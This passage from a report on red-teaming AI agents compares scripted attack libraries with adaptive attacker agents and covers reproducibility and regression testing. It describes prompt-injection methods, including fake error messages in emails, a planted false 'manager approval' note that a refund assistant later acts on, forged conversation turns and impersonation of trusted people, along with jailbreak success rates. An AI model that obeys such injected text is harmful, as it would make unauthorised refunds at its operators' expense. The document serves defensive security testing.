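Attempts within an adaptive search are even less independent, because the attacker model writes each one in response to those before it. A search that settles on a bad idea early may waste all its remaining attempts on it. The whole search is therefore the unit to repeat, and ten searches of 50 attempts each provide ten observations, not 500. If six of the ten find a way to get the refund, the 95% confidence interval for the method's success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If none does, the upper bound is still about 26%.

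This makes agent-driven tests expensive to repeat, and few researchers repeat them many times. Erdem cites a survey that found most studies of AI attackers used between one and ten runs per model.

Changing how many attempts an attack gets also changes the test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites its request with one that uses a fixed science-fiction template. On Vicuna, an old open model, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 replies and the template had one. When each had at most five replies, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also used one rewriting search instead of five, so the reply limit may not explain the whole reversal.

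### Why fixed payloads age

A script that sends the same attack prompts for years can stop measuring what it used to. If the prompts come from a public library, the target's developers can read them and may train the model to refuse them or add a filter that recognises them. If the library's success rate then falls from 30% to 2%, the target may have become more robust in general, or it may have become better only at blocking the prompts in that library.

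*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that after a benchmark published its stored attack texts, the success rate of one type of attack on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%. The benchmark's developers think this was probably due to safety patches, which is a reasonable guess, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. For one IBM model, the gap was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that public prompts had been in the training data. But the new prompts also differed in style, with many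 presented as business or research requests, and may have been harder.

Fixed templates can also fail on models that other attacks still break. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a family of fixed templates had a success rate near zero on both models, while an adaptive tree search succeeded 8.5% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The search's advantage may come from feedback as well as fresh wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the templates' age. In the MLCommons results, three recent models gave fewer unsafe replies to attack prompts than to the plain requests. Those models may have learned to treat a familiar attack format as a warning, though the attacks might also have garbled the requests.

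The rival explanation is that newer models really are safer. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 models, found lower success rates on newer ones, and attributes the drop to better safety training. That is probably part of the reason, but success rates for established methods would fall in much the same way under either explanation. Newer models also aren't always harder to break. The study of Anthropic's models found that two attack methods had a combined success rate of 8.2% on the newer Fable 5.1 and 2.7% on Fable 5.

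Damianakis and Psounis conclude that, as targets improve, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures "the staleness of its own templates". They also report that training on known attacks can shift a weakness elsewhere. When Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to obey instructions hidden in text a user had pasted.

A tester can partly separate improvement from familiarity with the library's payloads by writing new payloads that use the same techniques, then sending both sets to the old and new versions of the target. If the success rate falls from 30% to 2% for the library but only from 30% to 25% for the new payloads, most of the improvement is familiarity. If both rates fall to 2%, the target has probably become more robust to those techniques. This comparison requires access to the old version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

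Testers can also replace the library regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) builds a benchmark from attacks on a group of development models, and testers can rebuild it as new models and attacks appear. Of 13 models outside that group, ten had a higher ASR than the group's average, so the attacks carried over well. However, a rebuilt benchmark is a different test, so its scores can't simply be added to the old one's trend line. The old attacks are still useful for checking that a fixed flaw hasn't come back.

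### What an adaptive run has to record

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) lists reproducible findings among its aims. To repeat a scripted test, another tester mostly needs the library, the settings and the version numbers. An agent creates its attacks during the run, so anything it doesn't save is lost.

| What to save | What it allows another tester to do |
|---|---|
| Every payload, exactly as sent | Replay a finding |
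| Full transcripts, including tool calls and errors | Check what happened and why |
| Dated versions and settings of the target, attacker and tool | Tell a changed model or tool from a changed result |
| The budget, in attempts, tokens and time | Compare success rates fairly |
| The stopping rule | Know whether the search ended at a success, at a limit or by a crash |
| The judge's version, instructions and verdicts | Judge the same replies again |
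| Failed attempts | Calculate rates and see which techniques the agent tried |

The application's starting state belongs in the record too, as does any memory from earlier runs.

Failed attempts are the easiest results to discard because reports usually feature the successes. ASPIRE keeps a map that separates confirmed, partial, failed and untested combinations. He et al. don't treat a failure as proof of security. *Agentic Security* recommends a separate label for tests that ran out of time, because presenting an unfinished scan as complete can make untested areas look safe.

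Full transcripts also let people correct mistakes in the analysis that they couldn't detect from success rates alone. Erdem reported in an early draft of the study that Claude had refused 42% of the time, but later checked the complete logs and found that all 91 supposed refusals were error messages from the overloaded service. Erdem also checked the program's code and found that it had never set a temperature for Claude, which had therefore run at 1.0 while the other three models ran at 0.3.

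## Pipelines that combine scripts and agents

Scripts take few resources to repeat, and agents are better at getting past a refusal, so a common proposal is to use both. The tester runs a scripted scan first, then has an agent search where the scan found nothing. The tester turns the agent's confirmed findings into scripted tests, so later runs can check for those flaws without another agent search.

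### The workflow on the refund assistant

The tester starts with a copy of the shop and the library of 200 emails, each with its slot set to a $500 refund. The tool sends every email ten times and resets the shop after each one. Suppose three emails get a refund, all of them fake error messages. The tester now has success rates to compare with next month's, and a log that shows some obvious gaps in what was tested. Every payload arrived by email, although the assistant also reads delivery notes, and none used the assistant's ability to save notes on a customer's record.

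The agent searches those gaps. Suppose that after 60 attempts it finds the two-step flaw described earlier, in which the assistant saves a false note about a manager's approval and later acts on it. The shop would have learned little from more testing of fake error messages, since the scan had already shown that they succeed.

A program then checks the ledger for the refund, and a person checks what the program can't, such as whether the live shop saves notes the way the copy does. The tester also replays the whole sequence 20 times, and it works eight times.

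The agent's email may contain a greeting, a long story and three claims of authority, most of which don't help the attack. To find the minimal version, the tester removes one sentence at a time, replays the rest, and leaves the sentence out if the attack still works. One replay per cut isn't enough, because a payload with a 40% success rate fails more often than it succeeds. With ten replays, the chance that such a payload fails every time is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. An email of 20 sentences could therefore take 200 replays. If a single success is enough to accept a cut, the tester will also accept 65% of the cuts that lower the success rate to 10%, so the tester needs to compare the final version's success rate with the original's.

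The minimal case shows that the flaw depends on the assistant trusting its own notes. The tester writes variants that still rely on this trust but change the customer, the amount or where the text is hidden. One extra test should contain a genuine approval, which the assistant ought to honour. Without it, a change that blocked every large refund would pass the tests.

These become regression tests, which check that a fixed flaw hasn't come back. The tester saves them with their judge and the shop's starting state, and the suite runs whenever someone changes the assistant's model, instructions or tools.

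Some tests eventually go stale. If the shop changes the refund tool so that it looks up approvals itself, replaying the saved email reveals much less, and an occasional replay is enough. A test is also stale if its payload fails while new wordings of the same technique still work. The tester should replace such a test quickly, because its passes wrongly suggest that the technique no longer works.

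### Who recommends it

OWASP's red-teaming manual of October 2026 divides an assessment into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence and impact assessment to reporting and remediation. In the shop, noticing the untested delivery notes would be part of mapping, and the saved note is an example of persistence. The manual emphasises measurable outcomes and integration with the defenders' work.

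According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, the last phase of the July draft has testers pair each confirmed exploit with a means of detecting it. Testers then add successful attacks to the automatic checks on new code and to the defenders' monitoring rules. The draft's metrics include the false-positive rate as well as ASR, which is a good reason to keep the genuine approval in the suite.

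OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project, provides software for this step. It turns known ways of abusing an agent into tests that run after changes to the agent's prompts, model, tools or memory. It covers risks such as approval bypass and insecure memory handling, and the saved note involves both. The procedure in OWASP's general testing guide also ends with a retest after the fix.

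Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) describes a similar order of work in its guide. Testers first try individual prompts, then develop attack signatures and procedures, and then red-team the entire system.

Vendors give similar reasons. HiddenLayer recommends automation because it provides a repeatable baseline for model updates and finds the easy flaws quickly. Braintrust's *LLM red teaming* (2026) argues that a report on one assessment can't verify that fixes survive later changes, and that a safety-critical test that starts failing again should block the change. Both companies have products to sell, but the argument for regression tests is sound and already familiar from ordinary software. It supports keeping findings as repeatable tests, but evidence from working systems is needed to show whether combining scripts and agents also discovers more flaws.

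### PIMiner's strategy library

PIMiner, one of the methods compared with AutoPI on AgentDojo, builds a library of attack strategies once and reuses it without changes. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) started PIMiner with an empty library and trained it on 20 scenarios each from AgentDojo and IPI Arena, against four target models in turn.

For each scenario, a "router" picks up to three strategies from the library. The attacker model reads them, writes an injection, diagnoses any failure and tries again, up to ten times. It also gets a summary of what happened in earlier scenarios with the same target. After each round of 20 scenarios, a "digester" sorts the successes by the mechanism that made them work. It adds an example to an existing strategy file if the mechanism is familiar and creates a new file if it isn't. It also uses failures to narrow the conditions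 a file lists for using its strategy.

Training produced seven strategies. Two of them, a forged turn in the conversation and a fake procedure that makes the harmful action a required step, account for about 80% of the stored examples. The library is therefore fairly narrow, like the output of other searches that reward only success. Some of it is also specific to one model. All eight examples of one strategy, imitating a person the agent already trusts, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

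With the library frozen, PIMiner broke 16 of 21 unseen IPI Arena scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13 on GPT-5.1, 9 on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 on Claude Opus 4.5. On AgentDojo, it broke 53% to 73% of scenarios on three small OpenAI models, while the best fixed template broke 2% to 23%. This difference exaggerates the library's value, because PIMiner had ten attempts per scenario and the templates' figures aren't success rates over ten attempts. All these targets are now old, and in the AutoPI comparison PIMiner did barely better than the fixed seed on the newer Claude Haiku 5.5.

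Wang and colleagues put the cost of training PIMiner at about $20, assuming that the tester's Claude Code subscription covers everything except calls to the targets. Their estimates for the full cost add up to about $147, including $115 for the attacker model. They compare the $20 with more than $100 for methods based on reinforcement learning. The comparison is fair because both figures cover only calls to the targets, but it leaves out most of PIMiner's training cost.

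### AutoRedTeamer's tools from published attacks

While PIMiner learns from its own attempts, *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets many of its attacks from other people's research. One of its agents searches for recent papers on jailbreaks and scores them for novelty and reported performance. The agent writes a program for each promising attack and tries it on a small set of harmful requests. If fewer than 30% succeed, it revises the program. For the shop, such an agent might read a paper on fake error messages and write a tool that rewrites any request as a fake error message.

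A second agent chooses among the tools during the test. It has a record of how often each one has worked, alone and in combination, and of which attacks succeeded on similar requests. The library began with four attacks designed by people, and the first agent added eight more, including a few it designed itself.

The following success rates are for 240 HarmBench requests. AutoDAN-Turbo is another attacker that builds a strategy library. The last row is for a single jailbreak text written by a well-known expert.

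| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 60% | 66% | 88% | 5% |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% |
| Expert's fixed jailbreak | 63% | 37% | 91% | 14% |

The fixed jailbreak beat PAIR and TAP on three of the four models. It is one of the four attacks in AutoRedTeamer's starting library, so the agent had a strong script to build on. Zhou and colleagues describe the other methods' results on Claude as near zero, although one of those results was 14%.

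AutoRedTeamer made 14 model calls per test case on Llama and PAIR made 26, a difference that matches the paper's claim of 46% lower cost. Adding the new attacks took another 82 calls. AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 before testing began, so reusing published work can save a lot of searching.

AutoRedTeamer can also write its own test cases from the names of 314 risk categories. For these tests, Zhou and colleagues left out encodings and similar attacks so that testers could reuse the final texts as seeds, which means the agent can supply material for scripts. On Llama 3 8B, these texts succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 21% for hand-written prompts in the same categories. But the system rewrites or replaces test cases that fail, so the final set favours texts that work on that model, and the 90% rate doesn't measure how well they would work on another.

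### 0DIN's probe packs

In PIMiner and AutoRedTeamer, an agent still writes or selects the attacks during the test. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, instead turns findings into ordinary scripts. When it released a free scanner built on garak in March 2026, 0DIN explained that researchers submit attacks, and a triage team reviews and classifies each one and makes a probe from it where appropriate. Some of the researchers presumably use agents to find the attacks.

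Testers who already use garak can download versioned packs that add the disclosed attacks to it, according to 0DIN's *Probes*. Adding a probe is largely mechanical. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* describes a single configuration file that holds a shared list of disclosed attacks. Once someone adds an entry and runs a generator, the probe is available in both frameworks that 0DIN supports.

0DIN's *Featured Vulnerabilities* lists six probes that come with the scanner. Each consists of an original prompt and 34 variants, for 210 texts in all, and the report gives a success rate for every variant. The separate rates are useful because a probe that works in only one of its 35 forms suggests a different problem from one that works in 30. The attacks try to elicit content such as dangerous chemistry and copyrighted text, so they could show the shop whether a tactic works on its model, but not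 whether the model would pay out $500.

0DIN, the scanner's vendor, says it adds new techniques before they appear in the news. Checking this claim would require running the packs and garak's standard probes on the same targets at several dates. The six featured attacks have public threat reports, so they can become less effective over time, like any other published payloads. During the launch week, 0DIN offered probes for undisclosed attacks through an invitation-only trial of its hosted service.

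### What a fixed text loses

The three systems save different things.

| System | What it saves | What can still adapt in a later test |
|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | Strategy files with a template, examples and known failures | The choice of strategy and the wording, after every attempt |
| AutoRedTeamer | Programs that transform a request | The choice and combination of programs |
| 0DIN's packs | An attack prompt and its variants | Nothing, unless the tester adds an adaptive tool |

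A saved text is easiest to replay, but it contains only one version of the attack. For example, if the tester saves the agent's email about the manager's approval and the shop later renames its customer notes or moves approvals to another system, the email may stop working even though the assistant still trusts whatever it has written down. An attacker model with a strategy file could write a new email that fits the changed setup.

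On Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner broke six of the 21 IPI Arena scenarios with its first injection and three more within ten attempts. Some of that gain may come from extra tries alone. Even the first injection had advantages over a stock payload, because the attacker model wrote it for that scenario and often had notes from earlier scenarios. Saving the strategy as well as the text takes almost no extra work and lets testers reuse either one.

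### Does the mix beat spending everything on one method?

No published ablation settles how to divide a budget between scripts and agents. Zhou and colleagues varied AutoRedTeamer's attack library and got a success rate of 82% on Llama 3.1 70B with all 12 attacks, 78% with only the eight the agent had added, and 75% with only the four human ones. (Their text once gives 86% for the full library, where the table has 82%.) If they used all 240 requests, the gap between 82% and 78% is about ten requests, and the libraries also differed in size. More importantly, the same agent chose the attacks in all three conditions, so the experiment tests what the library should contain and provides little evidence about how to divide the budget.

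In the PIMiner ablation, Wang and colleagues removed the strategy library and the notes on earlier scenarios, which left an attacker much like PAIR. Its average success rate on four unseen targets was 19.8 points lower than the full system's with one attacker model and 17.8 points lower with another. Removing only the library or only the notes also reduced performance somewhat. In a separate test, they added the library to PAIR, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker and GPT-4o mini as the target, and the number of scenarios PAIR broke rose from three to 11 of 21.

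But both sides had ten attempts per scenario, not counting those used to build the library. That training could take up to 1,600 attempts (eight rounds of 20 scenarios, ten attempts each). If the plain attacker had been given those attempts, it would have had about 19 more for each of the ablation's 84 pairs of scenario and target, and might have caught up. A company that tests one assistant once could reasonably spend its money on extra attempts instead of training. If it had 50 assistants to test, the training cost per assistant would be very small.

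In the GPT-OSS-20B experiment, an adaptive search that started from curated seeds did better than both fixed templates and the same search without the seeds. This is the best equal-budget evidence on combining scripts and agents, though it is imperfect. On AgentDojo, combining AutoPI's sweep with its refined seed mostly added techniques rather than successes.

An agent probably benefits from a library, and combining scripts with agents probably mainly adds breadth. Nobody seems to have compared how many distinct flaws that people could confirm are found by a script, an agent and a mix of the two on the same budget.

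A tester can decide when to switch from the script to the agent by comparing what the next finding is likely to cost with each. In an invented example, the 200 original emails cost $10 and reveal four flaws, and 1,000 encoded and translated versions cost $50 and reveal one more. If the agent has been finding a new flaw for about every $30, the tester should start it after the first 200 emails. With so few findings, a real tester could estimate these rates only roughly.

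### Estimating what both missed

Running both methods also gives the tester a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered, based on the overlap between the findings. Suppose the script finds 20 distinct flaws in the shop's assistant and the agent finds 15, six of which the script also found. The tester then knows of 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 flaws.

The script found six of the agent's 15 flaws, or 40%. If the agent's findings are a fair sample of all the flaws, the script also found about 40% of the total, which would make the total 20 / 0.4 = 50. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Chapman's formula corrects a bias that this simple version has in small samples:

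N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flaws the two methods found, and m is the number found by both. The estimated total is (21 × 16 / 7) − 1 = 47, so there are about 18 flaws that neither method found.

That number is very uncertain. The usual formula for its variance is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

which gives 108, or a standard deviation of about 10. An approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 27 to 67. Since the tester already knows of 29 flaws, anything from none to about 38 could remain, even if all the assumptions hold.

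The estimate assumes that the assistant didn't change between the two runs, that false alarms have been removed from both lists, and that the tester can tell whether two findings are the same flaw. The estimate will be very large if every new wording counts as a separate flaw, because the lists will hardly overlap, and small if all emails that claim authority count as one flaw.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is independence, which means that the agent must be no more likely to find a flaw the script found than any other flaw. In practice, some flaws are easy for any method to find. Suppose the assistant has 100 flaws, 20 easy and 80 hard. The script finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, which makes 12 + 8 = 20. The agent finds 45% and 7.5%, which makes 9 + 6 = 15. Even if the two methods are independent within each group, they will share on average 20 × 0.6 × 0.45 = 5.4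 easy flaws and 80 × 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.6 hard ones, or six in all. The tester sees the same numbers as in the first example and estimates that 18 flaws remain, but 71 do.

Shared blind spots have the same effect, but more extreme. If both judges flag only single refunds above $50, neither tool will ever report four refunds of $45. The shop could have 30 such flaws and the estimate would still be 47. The estimate is best read as a rough minimum for the flaws that remain. A large estimate is a good reason to keep testing, but a small one is much weaker evidence that the tester can stop.

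The workflow can instead make the estimate too high, because an agent that searches only where the script found nothing will rarely find the same flaws. With no overlap, the formula gives (21 × 16 / 1) − 1 = 335, which mostly reflects the instructions the agent received. To use the estimate, the tester has to run the agent at least once without telling it what the script found.

### Objections to the combined workflow

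Such a run means paying to find some flaws twice. In the example, six of the agent's 15 findings were already on the list. Using two tools also requires two connections to the shop and two labelled samples for checking the judges. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives prices for outside help from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of the full system. A small shop may do better to spend the money on one scan and a refund tool that enforces the limit.

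Triage can become the bottleneck. If an agent reports 60 successes, somebody has to read 60 transcripts, which takes ten hours at ten minutes each. Many will be false alarms or the same flaw in different words. Grouping them by cause first helps, and also keeps the test suite from growing too fast. If the shop adds five tests a week and replays each one 20 times, after a year every change to the assistant will trigger 5,200 runs.

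Developers can also overfit to the saved tests. The quickest way to pass the false-approval test is to tell the assistant to ignore notes that mention a manager, but an email that mentions the owner instead might then work. The tester can judge the fix with variants that the developers never see. Zhou and colleagues warn that the attacker can overfit too, because an adaptive tool may find narrow exploits that work on only one model. The shop would learn very little from a suite full of those after it next changes models.

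Zhou and colleagues also warn that overgeneralised results could create a false sense of security. It is particularly easy to read too much into a passed regression suite, which is evidence only that some old flaws haven't come back at success rates high enough for the number of replays to detect. It provides no evidence about undiscovered flaws. A team that passes all 260 tests in December may not have looked for new flaws since March, so the report should give the date and budget of the last such search next to the number of passes.
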